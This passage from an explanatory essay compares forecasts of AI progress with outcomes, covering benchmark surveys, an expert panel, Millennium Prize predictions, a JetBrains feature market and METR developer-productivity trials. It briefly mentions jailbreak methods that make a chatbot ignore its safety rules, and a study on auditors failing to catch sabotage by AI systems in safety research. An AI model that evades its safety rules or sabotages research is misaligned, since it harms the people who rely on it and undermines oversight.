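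On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code a model starts with and 1 is the level human experts reached. The forecasters correctly expected models to slightly outperform the experts. They overestimated only the SWE-bench Verified score. Some argued that benchmark scores usually rise quickly once models start doing well, and predicted a score close to the test's practical ceiling of about 90%.

On Cybench, the forecasters predicted an improvement of 27 points, but scores rose by 47. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen people and found two likely reasons for the underestimate. Many based their forecasts on the test's difficulty instead of extending its past scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at cybersecurity competitions might also be good at real attacks. This second group may have judged what models could do more accurately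 than their forecasts suggest.

The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect overall, but some forecasters were further off. The median forecast was about 30% below the final score among people who answered before o3's release, and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The first group had seen a best score of 2%, and the second had seen it jump to 24% in about a month. An Epoch AI writer who knew the benchmark well expected in May that the score would clearly pass 50% by December. He later thought he had read too much into o3's jump, and into the labelling of half the problems as "graduate level" and only a quarter as "research level".

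Several of these measurements are also less exact than they look. The 24% for o3 came from OpenAI's own test. Epoch AI, which used its own tests to settle the forecast, got at most 18.7% for the same model. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems. OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecasters were partly predicting scores on a version of the test that didn't exist yet.

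Some people also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, which is almost perfect calibration. This is limited evidence, though, because more than a hundred people were predicting each of the same five numbers. Only 70% of the ranges for Cybench and 58% of those for revenue contained the answer.

Revenue forecasts were the furthest off. Many people expected revenue to double or triple, based on previous growth. The starting figure was also out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Even tripling the correct end-of-2024 figure of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low because revenue grew about 4.8 times.

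These forecasters expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else, but they underestimated how much people would pay for AI. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about it. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

In the survey, respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but were no more accurate. They did slightly worse, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.39). Expecting powerful AI soon therefore doesn't seem to explain the survey group's success. A more likely reason is that the group had to forecast only one year ahead, while the tournament's participants had to forecast two or three. AI Digest has since opened a survey for 2026.

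### A panel that answers every month

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has been surveying a larger and more carefully chosen group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 specialists from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy organisations. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, so it will eventually be possible to compare all three groups' scores on AI alone, which the 2022 tournament didn't allow.

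For now the panel mainly shows how the groups' expectations differ. The median specialist expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The specialists thought AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by then, and the public thought 10%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the specialists and expected slightly less progress where they didn't. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave much the same answers as each other, which is surprising given economists' reputation for doubting AI.

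Individual views vary so much that the groups overlap heavily. A randomly chosen specialist was only 16% more likely than chance to expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. To check whether careless answers explained the gap, Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly. Neither set consistently expected more progress.

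The FrontierMath forecasts haven't reached their deadline, but the public's forecast already looks low. By the end of 2025, models had scored 40.7%, only about nine points below what the public expected for the end of 2030.

### What 23% meant

The institute made a mistake when it first reported one of the panel's questions, which described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average specialist saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030. Newspapers and policymakers could easily have quoted this as the experts' probability of something close to the AI companies' boldest predictions.

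The institute had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for the world then, not how likely each scenario was. Suppose one specialist is certain that AI will progress moderately, but thinks 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel will choose the rapid scenario, and otherwise expects nobody to. Both can reasonably answer 23%, although the first is sure the rapid scenario won't happen.

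A reader explained the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its wording. In the corrected report, the average specialist expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. A commenter on that post also complained that even the scenario labelled "slow" described more progress than many forecasters expect. If so, the choice of scenarios may have led people towards faster forecasts, much as question order changed the answers in the 2016 survey.

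### How far the panel moved by 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel answered another of its first questions a second time, about how important AI will be by 2040. On the scale used, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the averages for people who answered both times.

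| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters changed their forecasts most, closing about half of the gap between themselves and the specialists. The public's forecasts hardly changed. The superforecasters' change is what one would expect if they had noticed that they kept underestimating AI, but nobody can check until 2040 whether it made their forecasts more accurate.

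The same survey included forecasts of how long a software task AI models could handle at the end of 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures task length by the time a skilled person needs, and finds the longest tasks a model can do before its success rate falls below 80%. When the survey opened, the highest result was an hour and a half. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for specialists, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed and almost eight months before the end of the year, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos, which already exceeded the public's forecast.

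Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December means doubling about every seven months. METR had estimated roughly that rate for the long-run trend in 2025, so the specialists' short-term forecast was close to a simple extrapolation. Their longer-term forecast was slower than that trend, which would take 3.4 hours to 8 hours by the autumn of 2027. The median specialist gave even odds of reaching 8 hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. All three groups expected progress to slow down soon, and the public expected it almost to stop. They may have had good reasons, but the Mythos result suggested that progress was speeding up.

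The panel was much more cautious about general intelligence than about any one test. The institute asked when most panellists would agree that AI could outperform a very good professional at nearly all the tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median specialist gave this an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it did happen by then, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Someone can expect high test scores and still give a date this late if they think tests measure only a small part of what professionals do.

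### A coding forecast that lasted a few weeks

In an earlier round, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the panel predicted scores on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median specialist expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

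A reader pointed out in the comments that the set contained only 15 problems, so the specialists' prediction of 14% meant about two problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. When the panel answered, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

With so few problems, luck can change the score considerably. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about one time in six. The forecast was also for the best score by any model, and when companies release many models, the best result is likely to be a lucky one. The size of the specialists' error is therefore uncertain, but they were probably too pessimistic, since OpenAI's system later beat every human at a top programming contest in 2026.

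### Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous mathematics problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the other six. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) report, the median specialist estimated 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The superforecasters and the public gave similar estimates.

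Forecasts varied widely around these medians. A quarter of the specialists gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

People with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Reporters later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. These forecasters also argued that AI is easier to train in mathematics because a computer can check the work.

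People with low forecasts gave more weight to how long the problems had gone unsolved. Many thought a solution would need deep new concepts and that existing kinds of AI could only recombine known techniques. One contrasted Olympiad problems, which known methods can solve and gifted students spend an afternoon on, with problems that can take up an entire career. Another quoted the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

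AI passed that point about a year after the survey. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). OpenAI then proved half of another problem, on Yang–Mills theory, and Douglas, Gross and colleagues confirmed the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026).

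Hassabis's date was roughly right, though a rival company reached the milestone first. Executives often promise too much, so it was sensible as a general rule to dismiss such remarks as corporate publicity, but here the rule led people to ignore the best evidence they had. Some forecasters reacted similarly to AlphaGo in early 2016, giving little weight to DeepMind's willingness to play Lee.

### How the fine print changes the score

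The median specialist's 10% forecast for 2027 will probably score well despite these proofs. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute says it is, and the institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A proof published in autumn 2026 can't count before autumn 2028, so the 2027 question should resolve as "no", which would give a 10% forecast a Brier score of 0.01.

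Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, noticed this rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explained that the rule was why he put 2027 at only 2%, while he put 2030 at 40% and 2040 at 80%. His 2030 forecast was about twice the median of either group. Hassabis's statement influenced it most, and Mayland assessed that statement partly by asking whether Hassabis was a serious person.

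Mayland also applied an outside view, based on the fact that the problems had existed for about a hundred years on average and only one had been solved. But all the past attempts were by people, so they were a poor guide to what AI would do. He partly corrected for this by keeping Moravec's paradox in mind. When he imagined having been wrong, he thought he was more likely to have underestimated AI than overestimated it.

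If the Clay Institute accepts one of the autumn proofs before the end of 2030, Mayland's 40% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.36, and the median forecasts of about 20% will have scores of about 0.64. Acceptance by then isn't certain, because the Poincaré proof took more than seven years from publication to the prize. The same delay would push recognition of the 2026 proofs to 2033 or later, in which case the lower forecasts would score better. Computer checking should speed up acceptance, but the two-year wait would still apply.

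The 2030 forecasts therefore depend partly on how quickly people expected a committee to act, as well as on what they thought AI could do. Someone who thought AI would solve a problem in 2027 could still have given a 20% chance if they expected the committee to be slow. The 2040 forecasts are better evidence of what people thought AI could do, because the rules leave plenty of time for a proof found by the early 2030s to count. The median specialist gave a 40% chance that no such solution would count even by 2040, and AI produced two solutions within 15 months of the survey.

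Metaculus forecasters were also cautious, but under different rules. In *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 people gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. That question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The Riemann proof might fail the first condition because Alpöge guided Claude's approach. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents have a stronger claim to having worked independently. An older question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), asked who would solve the next problem, almost regardless of when. Its 230 forecasters gave AI a 38% chance.

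## Practitioners judge features and research ideas not yet built

The Millennium Prize problems had been famous for decades when the panel made its forecasts. Programmers and researchers more often have to judge things nobody has tried, such as whether a coding tool will get a new feature or which of two methods will do better in an experiment.

Sergeyuk, Koshchenko and colleagues (2025) interviewed 35 people for *Bridging Developer Needs and Feasible Features for AI Assistants in IDEs*, a study of new features for AI assistants in integrated development environments (IDEs), the programs in which programmers write and test code. All but three interviewees were programmers. Fifteen used such an assistant, 12 had stopped using one and 8 had never used one. Most of the team works at JetBrains, which sells IDEs. The team later added a prediction market in which JetBrains employees bet on whether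 some of the features the interviewees wanted would be released.

Almost everyone in the study builds software, so the main division is between people who use coding assistants and people who work for a company that makes them.

All three groups of interviewees wanted assistants that act without being asked. One interviewee wanted a warning as soon as they wrote code that reads past the end of a list. Another had about 20 open tasks at work and sometimes forgot which one they were doing. The researchers drew up 38 possible features, including coding through a brain-computer interface. Seven reviewers helped them choose 12 that they could define clearly and that seemed feasible within a year, so nobody bet on the features that looked infeasible.

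### How the market worked

In an ordinary prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1, for example, if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely expects to profit by buying at any price below 70 cents, and buying pushes the price up. A price of 60 cents suggests that the traders as a group put the chance at about 60%. JetBrains Research's *Help Predict the Future of AI in Software Development!* mentions an early company market from 1990, in which employees of Project Xanadu bet on their own product. At Google, about 20% of employees placed bets over three years, according to Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*.

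The JetBrains market was simpler. For each feature, participants bet on whether JetBrains would release it within six months and whether any coding tool would. Each of the 102 participants got 500 virtual coins to bet, and the probability was the share of coins on "yes". For example, people bet 500 coins in total on whether JetBrains would release a feature that turns sketches into code. About 50 of those coins were on "yes", so the probability was 10%.

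Betting opened in December 2024 and closed on 1 June 2025. The three best forecasters won $1,500, $1,000 and $500. In July, four experienced colleagues decided which features had come out, using a report on JetBrains' products and 20 other tools. The participants included 34 software developers and 20 team leads, but only four machine-learning engineers.

This way of calculating probabilities is weak because it counts coins instead of people, and because some questions attracted very few people. The published activity figures imply that 37 people bet on whether JetBrains would release an assistant that takes the whole project into account, but only five on whether any tool would take a company's business context into account. Those five bet 272 coins, 22% of them on "yes", and a sixth person betting 100 coins on "yes" would have raised the probability to 43%.

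Coins bet in December still counted in June, so the final figures mix forecasts made six months ahead with bets placed when the answer may already have been visible. Early bets on "no" would hold the probability down even after a tool clearly had the feature, whereas the price of a contract in an ordinary market would jump to nearly $1.

### What the employees got right

The table shows the final probabilities and whether each feature came out in time. Bold marks the four forecasts on the wrong side of 50%.

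| Feature | Any tool | Released? | JetBrains | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code across several files | 98% | yes | 92% | yes |
| Awareness of the whole project | 82% | yes | **41%** | yes |
| Turning sketches into code | 90% | yes | 10% | no |
| Unprompted documentation | 33% | no | 17% | no |
| Unprompted automation of repetitive tasks | 24% | no | 13% | no |
| Labelling AI-written code | **18%** | yes | 18% | no |
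| Awareness of business context | **22%** | yes | 10% | no |
| Daily summary of work | **15%** | yes | 14% | no |
| Real-time refactoring (reorganising code) | 19% | no | 8% | no |
| Unprompted optimisation | 19% | no | 8% | no |
| Unprompted debugging | 6% | no | 8% | no |
| Coding by brain-computer interface | 4% | no | 1% | no |

The employees were right on 20 of the 24 questions, but someone who always said "no" would have been right on 16. On JetBrains' own products, they got 11 of 12 right, only one more than they would have by always saying "no".

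The JetBrains employees' probabilities had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.04 for whether a feature would come out in JetBrains' products and 0.19 for whether it would come out in any tool. Someone who knew how many features would come out, but not which, would have scored 0.14 and 0.25. The employees did better on both, especially for their own company, whose plans they could partly see.

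All four misses were too pessimistic, which Sergeyuk and colleagues call a "conservative bias". The forecasts for JetBrains don't show this bias. Their probabilities add up to 2.4 expected releases, and there were two. The probabilities of release by any tool add up to 4.3, and there were six. Most of that difference comes from the nine features rated below 50%, where 1.6 releases were expected and there were three. If the probabilities were right and the releases independent, three or more of those nine features would still be released about one time in five, so the apparent pessimism could be luck.

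### What the "strong alignment" was

Sergeyuk and colleagues report a "strong alignment" between developers' needs and practitioners' judgement on features for writing code and understanding its context. The phrase is still in the abstract of the version they presented in April 2026, *Developer Needs and Feasible Features for AI Assistants in IDEs*. It is based on three features, not on a correlation or any other statistic: writing code across several files, awareness of the whole project, and turning sketches into code. Interviewees wanted all three, and employees correctly predicted that each would be released in some tool.

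That is weak evidence of agreement. All 12 features came from the interviews, so the nine that the employees rated as unlikely were things users wanted. The employees also put the chance that JetBrains itself would offer awareness of the whole project below 50%.

Employees rated the proactive features, in which an assistant acts unprompted, as unlikely to come out in time, and none did, so these forecasts were correct. The paper nevertheless describes these features as "underestimated". The researchers may mean that employees valued them less than users did, but a forecast of whether a feature will come out doesn't measure how much anyone values it.

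It also can't show whether people think something is technically possible. Employees gave sketches-to-code a 90% chance of appearing in any tool but only a 10% chance at JetBrains. Most of that 80-point gap must reflect what they thought JetBrains planned to release, since they are unlikely to have thought the feature was feasible everywhere except at their own company. In *Developing AI Products Part 2*, Andrew Ng suggests judging feasibility by what competitors have built, and by that standard the feature was feasible for JetBrains too.

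The low probabilities for unprompted features may have the same explanation. While the market was running, a master's student at Delft University of Technology was designing and evaluating proactive AI in Fleet, a JetBrains editor (Kuo, 2025, *Proactive AI in IDEs*). An employee could have known that such features worked in a trial and still bet that they wouldn't reach customers by June.

### Checking the features against later tools

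The features that employees rated likely are now common. JetBrains' list of new AI features, which continues into 2026, includes several coding agents, which are programs that can carry out a whole task and change many files.

Some of the features they rated unlikely have also appeared. An experimental JetBrains plugin from 2026 has a Recap function that summarises a programmer's recent work, including what changed, why, and how the tests went. This is close to the daily summary that employees gave a 14% chance at JetBrains. The plugin also explains non-obvious code, which overlaps with unprompted documentation.

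In December 2025, about six months after betting closed, Google gave its coding agent Jules a proactive mode. In this mode, Jules scans a project for possible improvements, plans how to make them, and waits for approval (Google, *Enable suggested tasks to let Jules find issues proactively*, 2025). At first it looked mainly for the "to do" notes that programmers leave in their code. The mode is at least a limited form of the unprompted automation that employees had rated at 24%.

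The employees were right to answer "no" for the deadline they had, but several of the features became feasible within about a year. The brain-computer interface is the clearest exception. On Metaculus' *Will any coding tool introduce an integration with brain-computer interface technology*, 258 forecasters gave such an integration a 2% chance before November 2026.

JetBrains also put some of its questions to the public in 2025, so forecasts from a company that builds these tools can be roughly compared with those of outsiders. On Metaculus, three people gave a 95% chance of unprompted automation appearing in any tool, and three gave unprompted optimisation 88%. JetBrains employees had given 24% and 19%. The forecast on Metaculus' *Will any coding assistant introduce a proactive optimization feature* (2025) stood at 99.9% after eight people had answered.

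The public questions had a deadline of 15 December 2025, half a year later than the employees', so both groups could be right. Jules's new mode came out five days before that deadline, though a strict judge might not count acting on "to do" notes as optimisation. The public groups were also very small and may have been optimistic about everything. Two people gave the brain-computer interface 22.5%, while a much larger group gave it 2% with a later deadline.

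### Choosing between two research ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested judgements about research ideas. They gave people and AI models descriptions of two ideas with the same aim, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, and asked which had scored higher on a set of benchmarks. The scores settle which idea did better, whereas people can argue about whether a product has a feature.

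The ideas and results came from conference papers. Wen and colleagues collected 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing, and had people check the test pairs. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on the training pairs and connected it to a program that searches for relevant papers.

The developers in this study were 25 experts in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. On 45 pairs from their field, they were right 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The trained model got 64.4% on the same pairs. It got 77% on the full test set, but that figure can't be fairly compared with the experts' score because they didn't judge the full set.

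Those figures amount to 29 and 22 correct answers out of 45. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the experts' result is about 15 percentage points either way. Their true accuracy could be 60%, but it is very unlikely to be 80%.

### Whether the model remembered the answers

A language model may have been trained on the paper that contains the answer. To avoid this, Wen and colleagues tested only on pairs published after GPT-4.1's original training data cut-off. They also gave the same paper search to standard models such as OpenAI's o3, which did no better than guessing. If the search had found the results, o3 should have done well too.

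The model could also have learned superficial clues. Adding the name of a prestigious laboratory to the descriptions of losing ideas made little difference. The researchers then had a language model suggest other clues, such as favouring the more mathematical idea, and tested 289 of them. On average, the model's accuracy was 81.3% on pairs where following the clue gave the right answer and 68.5% where it gave the wrong one. The model seems to have used some of these clues, especially a preference for complex or specialised ideas, but it was still right more often than not when they gave the wrong answer.

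The strictest check used unpublished ideas. Another research group had paid experts to carry out 35 ideas for prompting language models, half of them written by people and half by an AI system. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the existing method it was meant to beat and removed ties, which left 33 pairs. Their model was right on 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. It may also be too low a baseline, because if most of the new ideas failed, always choosing the existing method would score well too.

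### Why published ideas are hard to tell apart

Researchers rarely publish an idea that failed completely, so both ideas in a published pair usually worked to some extent. An expert who is good at spotting hopeless ideas gets little chance to use that skill.

Suppose an expert rates ideas on a 100-point scale, with errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of 10 points. If one idea is really 20 points better than another, the expert will rate it higher 92% of the time. This falls to 64% for a 5-point difference and 53% for a 1-point difference. An expert who reliably tells good ideas from bad ones could therefore do little better than chance when comparing two good ones.

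Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, tested how much AI models' accuracy at choosing the better of two research ideas depends on the gap between the ideas' benchmark scores. They measured the gap in standard deviations of the scores on that benchmark. A model had to choose the better idea in both orders to be counted right, so random guessing would get 25%. A small model trained on such pairs was right on 71% of those about one standard deviation apart, and on about 85% of those two or three apart.

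GPT-5, which had no such training, got 62% on the closest pairs and 56% on the pairs furthest apart, though the widest group had only 91 pairs, so the drop may be due to chance. A wider gap makes a pair easier to judge only if the judge can detect some sign of it. The experts' poor result may mean that the ideas were too close together, or that a written description doesn't tell an expert much about how well an idea will work.

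The trained models' advantage also depended on the subject. Mule and colleagues tested them on 705 pairs from outside natural language processing, from papers published in 2024 or later. The best trained model scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%.

### Judging experiments before anyone runs them

The study of paired ideas has many more known outcomes than the JetBrains market, and companies' release plans can't affect them. But the experts only picked the winner of each pair. An expert who was barely sure would give the same answer as one who was certain, so the results can't show whether the experts were well calibrated. The market did produce probabilities for things that hadn't happened yet, but until the judges decided the outcomes, those probabilities could show only what the bettors collectively thought.

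A study of untried ideas needs someone to try them. Carrying out the 35 unpublished ideas took about 3,600 hours, an average of 103 hours each. AI systems can now do some of this work. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose changes to machine-learning programs and then carry them out. Five models predicted the new score after each change, and 269 changes produced usable results.

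The best of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and the worst got 69%. This was probably an easier task than Wen's, because the models saw the actual code and the researchers had asked for half the changes to make the score worse, so there were more bad ideas to spot. The models were worse at predicting how much the score would move. Opus 5.5's predictions explained about half the variation in results, and all five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus typically predicted 1.2.

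The models' predictions were no more optimistic for their own ideas than for other models' ideas. The study included no people, so it can't show whether researchers would have done better or favoured their own proposals.

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) asked researchers, including the person running each experiment, to predict the results of six real experiments. The researchers did poorly, as did ten AI models. There were only 22 sets of human predictions, so it would be hard to tell whether the people running the experiments predicted better than their colleagues.

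## Developers predict how much AI tools will speed them up

Programmers who use AI tools have seen them succeed and fail on real work, so they should have a good idea of how much time the tools save. METR, which measures how long a task AI models can handle, tested this in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compares programmers' forecasts with the time they actually took.

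The developers here are 16 experienced programmers who work on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. Two groups of outsiders also made forecasts: economists, who are not developers, and machine-learning experts, who work on AI but had no part in these projects.

### A coin flip for every task

The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed real tasks from those projects, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took two hours on average.

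When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on corrections after a colleague reviewed the code.

The programmers' tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

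These percentages are easier to compare on a single task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI | Signed error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 76 | −43 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 | −39 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 | −57 |
| Economists' forecast | 61 | −58 |
| **Measured result** | 119 | – |

A programmer might expect a task that takes 100 minutes without AI to take 76 minutes with it, then need 119. That is 57% longer than expected, but only 19% longer than without AI. Time saved is also easily confused with increased speed. Finishing in 76 minutes instead of 100 saves 24% of the time but means working 32% faster.

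With only 16 programmers, the size of the slowdown is quite uncertain, but the forecasting error is much clearer. Even the low end of the interval, 102 minutes, is far above the forecast of 76 minutes.

The simple averages showed an even larger slowdown, 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be a little harder. The programmers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

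log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε,

where T is the actual time, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, F is the programmer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is random variation. The term β therefore compares tasks that the programmers expected to be equally long. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 gives 19%.

This correction works because the programmers were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones, though they were wrong about how AI would affect how long tasks took. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't.

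### The outside experts were further off

The 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts read a detailed description of the trial and the projects, and METR offered them money for accurate forecasts. On average the economists expected AI to save 39% of the time and the machine-learning experts 38%. The machine-learning experts' forecasts ranged from an 89% saving to no change, so none of them predicted a slowdown. At least one economist predicted a slowdown of 82%, which was much too large.

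The programmers' predictions were more accurate than those of the AI experts or the economists, and the AI experts did no better than the economists. Specialists and superforecasters had mostly underestimated AI test scores, but all three groups in this study greatly overestimated how much AI tools would speed up the programmers. The result surprised the researchers, according to Fortune.

The experts may have based their predictions on earlier experiments, which would have been reasonable. In two of these, programmers finished coding tasks 21% and 56% faster with AI. But researchers had written those tasks for the experiments, and in one experiment the task was to build a very simple web server from scratch. METR's programmers were changing projects that were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

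### Why AI slowed the programmers down

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way for the other ten. They warn that the trial was too small to test each cause properly.

Four of the five likely causes of the slowdown involve how well the tools suited the work. The programmers knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from AI, and it slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, and the programmers reported that AI sometimes changed unrelated parts of the code. Much of what they knew wasn't written down, such as which odd-looking line had to stay so that old data would still work. The tools were also unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and one wasted at least an hour on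 an AI attempt before throwing it away and writing the code himself.

The fifth likely cause was overoptimism. Nobody had to use AI, so programmers who noticed it was slowing them down could have stopped, and the average slowdown should then have been close to zero. The programmers probably kept using it because they believed it was helping.

AI slowed programmers who had used Cursor before (44% of them) about as much as those who hadn't, which suggests that inexperience with the tool doesn't explain the slowdown. Only one programmer initially reported more than 50 hours of practice, and that programmer seemed to work faster with AI. A second programmer later told METR that he had misreported his experience and actually had over 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and the apparent benefit disappeared when the two were counted together.

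METR also found evidence against several possible flaws in the experiment. The programmers rarely broke the ban on AI (3 of 54 labelled recordings), and those who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer when using AI. Measuring time from the recordings instead of from the programmers' reports made little difference to the result.

### Why they didn't notice

These causes help explain the slowdown, but not why the programmers still believed, after dozens of hours of work, that AI had saved them 20% of their time. When IBM's magazine asked about this, co-author Nate Rush said the study did "not fully speak to" it (Davison, in *Does AI really make coding faster?*).

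After working with AI, the programmers lowered their estimate of its speedup only from 24% to 20%, perhaps partly because none of them did the same task twice. When they finished a task with AI in two hours, they could only guess how long it would have taken without it. Comparing averages wouldn't have helped much either. Each programmer did about 15 tasks, and the forecast lengths had a standard deviation of around 70 minutes. With seven or eight tasks done with AI and a similar number without, the two averages would typically differ by about 35 minutes by chance alone. A 19% slowdown on a task of this length is only about 20 minutes, so the programmers' experience was too noisy to do much to correct a firm belief.

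In the recordings, programmers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said the work took less effort with AI, while others noticed no difference. If people judge time partly by effort, easier work may seem to take less time. The lower effort could also help explain why 69% kept using Cursor after the trial, but METR found no clear evidence that the programmers were accepting slower work because it was easier.

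Developers spent only about 4% of the time waiting for the AI, but people may not go straight back to work when it finishes. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls often looking at social media while a prompt ran and staying there much longer than the prompt took. The participant was more careful during the trial, so this habit probably affects everyday work more than it affected METR's result.

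### Saving time and doing the task

The trial measured how much time one generation of tools saved programmers on projects they knew well, not what the tools could do. METR had preliminary evidence that an AI agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change on its own, on tasks from several of the same projects. But the agent usually left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A tool can therefore do most of a task and still slow its user down, if finding and fixing the rest takes longer than writing the code would have.

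The 19% slowdown doesn't show that AI couldn't program in early 2025, or that it slowed down most programmers. Becker and colleagues thought it might well save time on new, small or unfamiliar projects. One participant who had never used a particular feature of his version-control software estimated that AI had saved him three hours on it, but the trial's main result makes such an estimate weak evidence.

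### A second trial with newer tools

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes another trial, which METR started in August 2025. By then, many programmers were using coding agents such as Claude Code. The trial included ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks.

The table again uses a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

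| Group | Change in time | Minutes with AI | 95% confidence interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | 119 | 102 to 139 |
| Returning programmers | −18% | 82 | 62 to 109 |
| New programmers | −4% | 96 | 85 to 109 |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero change. The small estimated saving for the new programmers is surprising because METR recruited them from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, where the first trial's explanation implies that AI should help more. The intervals overlap too much for this to be strong evidence against that explanation.

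METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much. The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

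### How missing tasks lower the estimate

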